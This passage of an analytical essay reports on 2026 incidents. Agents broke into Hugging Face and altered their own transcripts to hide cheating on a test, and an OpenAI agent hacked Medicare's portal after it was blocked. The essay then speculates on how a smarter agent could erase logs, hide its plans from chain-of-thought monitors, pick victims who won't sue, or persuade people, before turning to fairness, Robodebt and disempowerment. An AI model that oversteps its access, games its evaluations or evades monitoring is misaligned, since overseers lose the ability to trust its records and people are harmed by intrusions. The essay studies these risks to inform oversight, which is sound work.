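The first explanation of the attack, which Fortune (2026) reported in late July, was that the agents wanted the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues instead estimate that about 60% of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. They add that the two motives were often hard to separate.

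Their explanation begins with a fault in the test, which included some tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. An agent proved it had broken into a program by submitting a secret code from it, and within hours the agents had worked out how to generate these codes without breaking in. But the agents had read a paper about the test and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its code improperly. They attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues about this scorer.

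In fact OpenAI was not using such a scorer. The agents could have submitted the codes and received full marks.

Nobody could have worked this out from the attack alone. An investigator who knew only which files the agents had taken would reasonably have concluded that they wanted answers, and OpenAI still gave that motive in its own report, published on the same day as the outside one. Both accounts rely on chains of thought, which can leave out what drove a model's choice. But the scorer explanation has some independent support from the agents' actions, since they had spent days experimenting to find out how the scoring worked, and some had risked failing their own tasks to do so.

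The two reports also conflict on whether the records are reliable. To hide their cheating from the scorer, the agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small, obvious tests, but the researchers say they could have missed more skilful alterations. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the researchers.

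### An assistant that was also a suspect

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they also made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

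GPT-5.6 Sol did this work, and copies of it had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's software an innocent-looking label, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers never caught the model lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed. Their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans therefore depends partly on analysis by a model whose copies took part in the attack.

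They also failed to learn why a large share of the agents stopped at about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July. OpenAI had set the dates and agreed on seven questions with them in advance, so other questions were outside their remit. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they could say whether it had removed anything important. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US plane crashes.

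One of the excluded questions was how the agents had come to behave this way. OpenAI says training had sometimes rewarded such behavior. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a hidden piece of software found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the attack. This is a plausible cause, but the outside researchers had no remit to check it. METR had said in July that a full investigation, including of such causes, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

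### The Medicare portal

The Australian case involved a single agent and much less harm, but it took far longer to come to light. On 18 June OpenAI was testing an internal model by having it research public spending on medicine. When Medicare's statistics portal blocked some of the agent's requests, the agent found a way into the server, read internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

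Nobody in Australia noticed the intrusion into the Medicare web portal. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI discovered it only because the attack on Hugging Face had led the company to search its old records for similar behaviour. The search covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and the security team had written up the Medicare case by 12 August.

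OpenAI took another four weeks to tell the Australian government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on documents that the government released in November. They show that on 10 September OpenAI emailed an address meant for tips from the public, where the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

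| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| From the act to identifying the agents | 9 days | Up to 8 weeks |
| From then to telling the victim | Same day | About 4 weeks |
| Main records | Agents' messages and transcripts, and Hugging Face's own evidence | OpenAI's records of old runs, and the portal's logs |
| Main uncertainty | The agents' motive, and whether they altered records undetected | Why the government's systems missed the intrusion |

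Questioned by a parliamentary committee on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the intrusion might not have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. So Australia learned the cause because the company responsible looked for it and disclosed it. A separate government review recommended making such reports compulsory, with a deadline, and the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

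Unlike the scolded dog, OpenAI could cope with a long delay because it still had a record of what its agent had done. Most of the delay in both cases came from people not looking or not passing on what they had found.

### What a more capable agent could take away

The investigators needed logs that the agents had not destroyed. Some agents noticed that they could edit log files inside their own environments and correctly concluded that these were not the real record. But by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, which OpenAI did not copy until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think the agents probably didn't change the messages, partly because they had little reason to. A more capable agent that expected an investigation would have a reason to change them, and might do so without anyone being able to tell.

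The investigators also needed messages they could read. The agents wrote theirs in readable English, perhaps because they were not thinking about human readers, although according to OpenAI they encrypted some of what they took. At least 19 of them set up digital signatures so that others could be sure who had written a message, which if anything makes tracing easier. Agents that wanted privacy could encrypt everything or develop a shorthand that only copies of the same model understood, but they would also have to keep their plans out of their chains of thought.

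Evidence held by somebody else is harder to remove. The agents could not delete Hugging Face's list of stolen credentials, and the secret producers of CFC-11 could not control where the wind carried the gas. But outside evidence helps only if someone examines it. The Medicare portal had logs too, but its operator began checking them for the intrusion only after OpenAI's email. An agent that could tell which organisations don't check their logs could limit its intrusions to those organisations.

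### The case for optimism

These investigations can also be read as a success. With AI help, three people learned in six days what 1,200 agents had done over most of a week, and corrected the first account of the motive. In a post archived by The Code, one investigator says they mapped out the overall story and got a fairly good picture of how the agents reasoned on several important points.

Detection has also become faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this let it warn the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That claim is believable, but OpenAI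 made it after studying the attack, and the next attack may look different.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is still searching for older cases in tests going back to November 2025, and is spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models help examine about 50 petabytes of data. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. Anthropic told the committee that it had gone through hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases in Australia. Only AI systems could read this much material, so the results depend on how well those systems read it.

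The investigator quoted by The Code expects incidents like these to become harder to understand. According to the post, the team had no strong reason to think their AI assistants would try to sabotage the work. Investigators may not be able to assume the same of more capable models. They could test an assistant by hiding known incidents in the records and counting how many it reports. But an assistant that recognised the test could report those incidents and still leave out the real ones, much as Ofria's organisms came to behave differently when he was testing them.

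## Could people recognise and resist injustice from a far smarter agent?

Even if humans couldn't follow what a far more intelligent agent was doing to them, perhaps they could still ask whether they deserved it, object and organise. A dog scolded for something it didn't do can cower or hide, but a person in its place can ask what she is supposed to have done, deny it and appeal to somebody else. If that fails, she can look for others who have had the same treatment and go on strike with them.

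According to this argument, people would have to recognise that the agent had wronged them and be able to do something about it. Someone can meet one condition without the other. A prisoner may know he is innocent but be unable to leave his cell, and a customer who could stop an overcharge with one phone call may never read the bill.

Recognising an injustice takes more than feeling its effects. If lightning burns down one house and an arsonist burns down another, both owners lose their homes, but only the second is the victim of an injustice. To know that, she has to trace the fire to the arsonist. She also needs some standard of how people should treat one another, beyond the judgement that the outcome was bad for her.

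### Monkeys, dogs and unequal pay

Humans may not be the only animals that object to unfair treatment. In 2003 the primatologists Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal tested five female capuchin monkeys for inequity aversion, which means rejecting a reward because another individual got a better one for the same effort. A monkey earned food by handing a stone back to the experimenter. According to Arab News' *Monkeys Know Life Isn’t Fair, and It’s Not Just Sour Grapes*, the monkeys completed 95% of exchanges when both members of a pair got cucumber. When one got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the other completed only 60%. That fell to 20% when the first monkey got her grape without working. Some monkeys threw the stone or the cucumber out of the test chamber.

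A monkey may lose interest in cucumber just because it can see a grape. Brosnan and de Waal tested this by placing grapes in an empty compartment next door, and the monkeys also refused more often in that case. They refused less as the session went on, but tended to refuse more over time when a partner was eating the grapes. Five animals were too few to show whether this difference was real.

Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, combined the original data from 23 such studies, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. Animals refused slightly more often when a partner got a better deal, but the difference could have been due to chance. They refused more reliably when a better reward was visible, and giving that reward to a partner made no further difference. Ritov and colleagues conclude that the animals probably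 refused because they were disappointed, not because they were comparing themselves with their partners.

The estimated effect of the partner was almost exactly zero, but with a wide margin of error. The data are consistent with the odds of a refusal falling by about a third, or rising by about 40%, when a partner did better. Brosnan (2023), in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice*, still holds that some other species care about inequality. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) support her view in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*. They found that six bonobos refused more often when a partner did better, and that disappointment with the human experimenter couldn't explain it. However, the results of their second experiment only partly fitted inequity aversion.

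Ritov and colleagues left out dogs because most studies of dogs count how often a dog obeys rather than whether it accepts a reward. The best-known of these studies is *The absence of reward induces inequity aversion in dogs* (Range, Horn and colleagues, 2008). Scientific American's *Proto-Fairness?* describes how 29 dogs gave an experimenter their paw on command, up to 30 times. A dog that got nothing while its partner got bread stopped sooner and needed more commands than a dog that got nothing while alone. But the dogs didn't seem to mind getting bread while their partner got sausage, and none refused food.

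Friederike Range, who led that study, later helped to cast doubt on it. In the original study, when a dog was tested alone, the experimenter still moved a piece of food towards the partner's empty place and back, which may have kept the dog hoping for food. McGetrick, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived reward attainability may underlie dogs’ responses in inequity paradigms*, repeated the test with 20 dogs and added a cardboard box that received food in the partner's place. As a group, these dogs showed no inequity aversion. Ten of them did quit sooner beside a rewarded dog than beside an empty place, but they quit about as soon beside the box, which they are unlikely to have seen as being treated better than them.

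With only ten dogs, the experiment could not rule out a small difference between the box and partner conditions. McGetrick and colleagues also mention two earlier experiments, with 14 dogs each, in which dogs tended to quit sooner when only their partner got food than when neither dog did, although in one the difference could have been due to chance. Dogs may therefore notice what another dog gets, but none of these experiments suggests that they think they deserved the same.

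A capuchin that throws away her cucumber makes the inequality worse, because her partner keeps the grape. McGetrick and Range (2018), in *Inequity aversion in dogs*, point out that in human experiments, a person who refuses an unequal offer usually leaves both sides with nothing.

### What children will give up

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, used that arrangement with 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Two children sat facing each other, and one could accept or reject each division of treats. If that child rejected it, neither got anything.

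In all seven societies, children came to reject divisions that gave them one treat and the other child four, by the age of four to six in Canada and the United States and by about ten in the Mexican village. Only children in Canada, the United States and Uganda also came to reject divisions that gave them four treats and the other child one, and they did so several years later. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers, which might explain why Uganda was among the three.

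Blake and colleagues say the children may have rejected a smaller share to stop a rival from getting ahead, rather than from a sense of justice. But envy can still alert people to unfair treatment. A worker who looks into a colleague's higher pay out of jealousy may discover that the employer is breaking the law.

People react this way to machines too. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment by Sanfey and colleagues in which one player proposed how to split some money and the other could accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. People refused many unequal splits proposed by a computer, even though no other person stood to gain, but they refused the same splits more often when a human proposed them. People would probably feel some resentment towards an artificial agent that treated them badly, though perhaps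 less than towards a human who did the same.

In all these experiments, the participants could see what the other side would get. The children had little reason to reject one treat each, even though the experimenter had more treats. If an agent kept nearly everything for itself and gave every person the same small share, nobody could discover the unfairness by comparing shares with a neighbour. It could also make each offer privately, so that nobody knew what their neighbours had received.

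### Wrongs without a name

People can also lack the concept they need to describe a wrong. The philosopher Miranda Fricker gives an example in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), taken from a memoir by the journalist Susan Brownmiller. Carmita Wood worked in a physics department at Cornell University, where a senior professor kept touching her and once cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She developed pains in her back and neck, asked for a transfer and, when she didn't get one, resigned. She then applied for unemployment benefit. The form asked why she had left her job. She had no words for it that she could bear to write, so she put "personal reasons", and the office rejected her claim.

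In 1975 Wood told her story to a group of women connected with the university, and they found that every one of them had had a similar experience. They decided to hold a public meeting and needed something to put on the posters. After trying several phrases, they settled on "sexual harassment".

Fricker calls the wrong done to Wood a hermeneutical injustice. It happens when people can't make sense of an important part of their lives, or explain it to others, because their society has no concept for it. Fricker doesn't count every missing concept as an injustice. A patient whose illness doctors haven't yet identified may suffer because it has no name, but that may just be bad luck. Wood's case was an injustice because women had had little part in the professions that shape shared ideas, such as law, journalism and academic life. Men had called the professor's behaviour flirting, and theirs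 was the accepted description.

Other philosophers think Fricker makes women like Wood sound more confused than they were. Rebecca Mason argued in 2011 that marginalised people may understand their own experience quite well while everybody else does not. Wood knew enough to ask for a transfer, but she lacked a description of her experience that a benefits office would accept.

That reading is somewhat hopeful for people facing a smarter agent, since they could notice a new kind of wrong before they had a word for it. But the women at Cornell had each felt the harm, and they could meet to compare their experiences. Suppose a program decides which job advertisements each person sees, and never shows the best ones to people over 50. A woman of 55 who doesn't get an interview is somewhat disappointed, but she feels nothing about a job she never heard of. Her friends of the same age see the same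 poor list, so talking to them would only seem to confirm that there were few good jobs.

A researcher could catch this program by creating two false profiles that differed only in age and comparing the lists, but she would first have to suspect that age mattered. Conitzer's ants had no concept of a farm, so they could not have suspected one.

### Getting used to it

People who could recognise an injustice don't always want to. In 1994 the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed that people tend to see the social arrangements they live under as fair and natural, even when those arrangements put them at a disadvantage. They called this tendency "system justification". It would explain, for example, why a badly paid worker might agree that people like her are worth less. She gets some comfort from believing that the world is orderly, and she avoids a quarrel she expects to lose.

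In a 2012 experiment, Kristin Laurin and colleagues told people about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. Those who heard that the change was certain liked it more than a comparison group did, while those who heard that it would probably happen liked it less. People seem to resent a restriction they might still prevent and accept one they can't. They might therefore resent an agent less if its rule looked permanent than if it were still taking over.

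Lower speed limits are a mild restriction with obvious benefits, so we shouldn't assume from them that people come to accept everything they can't prevent. In a 2013 study using surveys of about 150,000 people, the psychologist Mark Brandt also found no general tendency for the people at the bottom of a society to defend it most strongly, which is one of the theory's boldest predictions.

People may also keep quiet without being convinced. *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) describes a Malaysian rice-growing village where the political scientist James Scott lived from 1978 to 1980. Poor villagers were polite to the landowners in person but called them stingy in private. They understood clearly how the landowners had broken older obligations. If surveyed in front of the landowners, the villagers would have seemed content. The tendency Jost and Banaji identified is real, but someone who studies obedience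 from the outside can easily overestimate it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how people can recognise injustice in practice. It was an automated scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly received too much. The tax office knew how much each person had earned in a year, but the correct benefit depended on earnings in each fortnight. Unless the person supplied other evidence, the system divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed she had earned that much every fortnight.

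Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$13,000 in total, and then loses her job. From January to June she claims unemployment benefit and truthfully reports no earnings. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year, at A$500 each. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, a simplified version of the real rule. The system calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, and bills her for A$2,600 that she does not owe.

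She knows she wasn't working in those months. But the system asked people to check their income for the year, and A$13,000 is correct, so confirming it could help create the false debt. Early letters also left out the number of the helpline for these debts. She would need payslips to prove her case, and the department asked about jobs people had left as long ago as 2010.

| When | Who | What they noticed or did |
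|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Lawyers in the Department of Social Services | Advised that averaging did not fit the law |
| From late 2016 | People who had received debt notices | Compared them online and published their stories under the name #NotMyDebt |
| Early 2017 | Colleen Taylor, who worked on the debts | Warned the head of her department that they were wrong |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals | Ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt |
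| November 2019 | The Federal Court | Declared one woman's debt invalid, with the government's agreement |
| May 2020 | The government | Announced refunds of A$721 million |
| July 2023 | A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes | Published its findings |

The commission's report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had already admitted that it had no right to about A$1.76 billion it had claimed from more than 400,000 people. In September 2025, more than ten years after the lawyers gave their advice, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

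The mistake was in a simple division. Correcting it took years because the people who understood it had no power to stop it, and most of the people it harmed didn't know how it worked. Some of them paid because they assumed a government department wouldn't have made such a mistake. The proposal that ministers approved no longer included the lawyers' warning. Carney's rulings bound the department only in the cases he heard. The tribunal didn't publish them, and the department didn't appeal, which would have put the question before a court.

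Something similar happened to Madeleine Masterton, the first person who sued. After she challenged her debt in the Federal Court in early 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left her with little to sue over. Deanna Amato, the woman in the November case, had received a bill for A$2,754. When the department finally looked at what she had earned each fortnight, it found she owed A$1.48.

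A far more intelligent agent could use the same methods much better. Robodebt applied one formula to everybody, so once a few people had worked it out, thousands of others could recognise what had happened to them. An agent that wanted to take A$2,600 from each of 400,000 people could give every one of them a different plausible reason, so the victims would have little in common. It could also predict who was likely to go to court and leave those people alone, so the remaining victims would have no test case to rely on.

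However, people would have better help than they had in 2016. Someone who received a debt letter could give it to a language model with their bank statements, and the model could probably point out the income averaging within a minute. A charity could run the same check on thousands of notices. This would have shortened Robodebt considerably. Against a much smarter agent, it would help only if the charity's model could find the pattern and wasn't controlled by that agent.

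### When the weak combine

People have long acted against injustice once they recognised it. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm collected reports from dozens of small societies, many of them hunter-gatherer bands, and described in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) how they treated men who tried to dominate the rest. The group usually began with gossip and ridicule. If that failed, people stopped obeying the man or moved away, and in extreme cases they killed him. Among the !Kung of southern Africa, a man named /Twi had killed others, and a group of people jointly killed him with poisoned arrows and spears. Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because people who are each weaker than the bully dominate him together.

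Thomas Hobbes explained in the 17th century why this can work. He thought people were roughly equal because even the weakest has enough strength to kill the strongest, either by a trick or by joining with others. A bully in a small band has to sleep, and he can't listen to every conversation. He is also no better at planning an ambush than the people planning one against him.

None of this necessarily holds for a far more intelligent agent. It might run as many copies in different places, so it would have no single body to attack and no time when all of it was asleep. It could predict how an ambush would go better than the people planning it. If it handled people's messages, it could also read what they said behind its back, which a bully has to guess.

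The villagers in Scott's book had no chance of driving out the landowners, so they resisted in smaller ways. They worked slowly, stole some rice, pretended not to understand and spread stories about the meanest employers. When landowners began to hire combine harvesters, which took away much of the poor's paid work, groups of women hinted that they would not transplant rice for anyone who used the machines. The landowners made it known that they could bring in workers from outside. The boycott had little effect, and the landowners kept using the harvesters.

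Scott argues that such resistance adds up, though he doesn't claim that it wins. For example, thousands of peasants may quietly evade a tax until the state gives up collecting it. But this only works against an opponent who can't watch everybody and who depends on the work that people are doing badly. Once the landowners had the machines, they no longer needed the villagers at harvest time, so nobody could put pressure on them by harvesting slowly.

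In both Boehm's and Scott's cases, people resist others of about the same intelligence. The cases are good evidence that humans will resist domination, even at some risk to themselves, but not that resistance succeeds against a far more intelligent agent.

We have to look for examples among animals such as Russell's gorillas, which do resist humans. In 2012 field workers in Rwanda watched two young mountain gorillas take apart a snare that poachers had set for antelope, a few days after another snare had killed a member of their group. The gorillas apparently recognised the snare as dangerous and knew how to disarm it. But mountain gorillas have become more numerous since the 1980s mainly because humans pay for rangers and vets.

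Unlike gorillas, humans will build the agent and may be able to bargain with it, as Grace expects. But bargaining, like the boycott, depends on having something the other side can't get more easily elsewhere.

### Talking people out of it

The women at Cornell and the people who fought Robodebt made progress because they talked to one another, but a smarter agent could take part in such conversations and influence them.

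Language models are already good at persuading people. In *This House Debates AI*, researchers entered Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters, and it won 51.2% of them. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that newer systems were more persuasive than human experts, including champion debaters. In their last experiment, an AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

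These two studies measured different things, so they can't be compared to get a rate of progress. Giving money to a children's charity is also quite different from accepting an injustice, because most people already approve of such charities and only need a reason to act. The donation experiment didn't test whether an AI could persuade people to give up something they valued and believed was theirs, which would be more worrying.

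In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello and colleagues had about 2,000 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4, which tried to talk them out of it with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. This was a good result because the theories were mostly false. But a person who suspects that an agent is secretly cheating her also believes in a conspiracy, and hers may be true. An agent that could argue with each suspicious person separately, using whatever evidence that person found convincing, might persuade most of them that it wasn't cheating them.

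The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who is sceptical of such fears, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to fool about things that matter to them, and that propaganda has mostly failed when it contradicted what people could see for themselves. If he is right, nobody could easily convince the woman with the A$2,600 bill that she had been working in March. The woman of 55 is in more danger because she has never seen the jobs that the program hides from her, so nothing in her own experience contradicts a friendly explanation that the market is slow.

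AI systems could also persuade people in the other direction. A trade union might use one to explain averaging to its members, and many people would probably believe it more readily than a leaflet. The danger is greatest when people hear mostly from a single agent. An earlier study of almost 77,000 people by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. People who cared only about the truth would then be at a disadvantage against an agent trying only to win.

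### Losing influence without a culprit

In every case so far, somebody has done something wrong, even if the victims couldn't see it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people might lose control of their societies even if nobody does anything wrong and no AI system tries to seize power.

The argument starts from why institutions serve people at all. People vote and choose what to buy but, less obviously, companies also need them as workers, and governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that treats its people very badly has to worry that they will stop working, leave the country or refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems come to do these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less and will have less reason to look after them.

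Nobody would have to intend this. Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with a program that is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. Its customers get better loans, and a bank that didn't follow would lose business. The tax office does the same, then the army. Each change may be an improvement on its own, so people would never have an obvious point at which to object. The changes also reinforce one another. Once most wealth comes from machines, the companies that own them can influence the laws more than voters can, and those laws can make it easier to replace more people.

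Inequity aversion helps little here, because no particular decision gives anyone a better deal. A strike wouldn't work either, because by the time people wanted to strike, employers would hardly notice. Even Robodebt ended only because a tribunal member, some lawyers, several journalists and a judge did their jobs, and AI systems might take over those jobs.

One reply is that people can act against a harm even if nobody is to blame for it. The chemists who invented CFCs had wronged no one, and governments still agreed to ban the chemicals. Statistics could reveal such a harm, as ozone measurements did with CFCs. If the share of income that goes to wages kept falling, or if human judges decided fewer and fewer court cases, people could notice the trend without understanding every decision behind it. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have. But governments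 could ban CFCs because they were stronger than the companies that made them, and they wanted to because their voters were at risk of skin cancer. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, both conditions weaken as the problem gets worse.

Oil-producing countries offer some evidence on whether this has to happen. Political scientists have long argued that governments which live on oil money can ignore their citizens because they don't need their taxes. That seems to describe several oil states fairly well, but not Norway, which had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969. It put most of the revenue into a public fund, and its government still answers to voters. Institutions that already work well can apparently keep serving people after they stop needing people's money, although Norway still needed its people for nearly everything other than money.

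A second reply is that losing influence might not be bad for people. A superintelligence, or an economy run by many AI systems, could in principle treat people better than human governments do. The gap in knowledge wouldn't by itself be an injustice, just as a patient isn't wronged merely because his surgeon knows more than he does.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. In his view, the wrong lies in living under a power that you can't check, whatever that power does. People who accept this would not need to follow a smarter agent's plans, or trace any harm to it, to know that something was wrong. They could find out whether anyone was still able to overrule it or switch it off, preferably by testing this on small decisions while they could still expect it to work.
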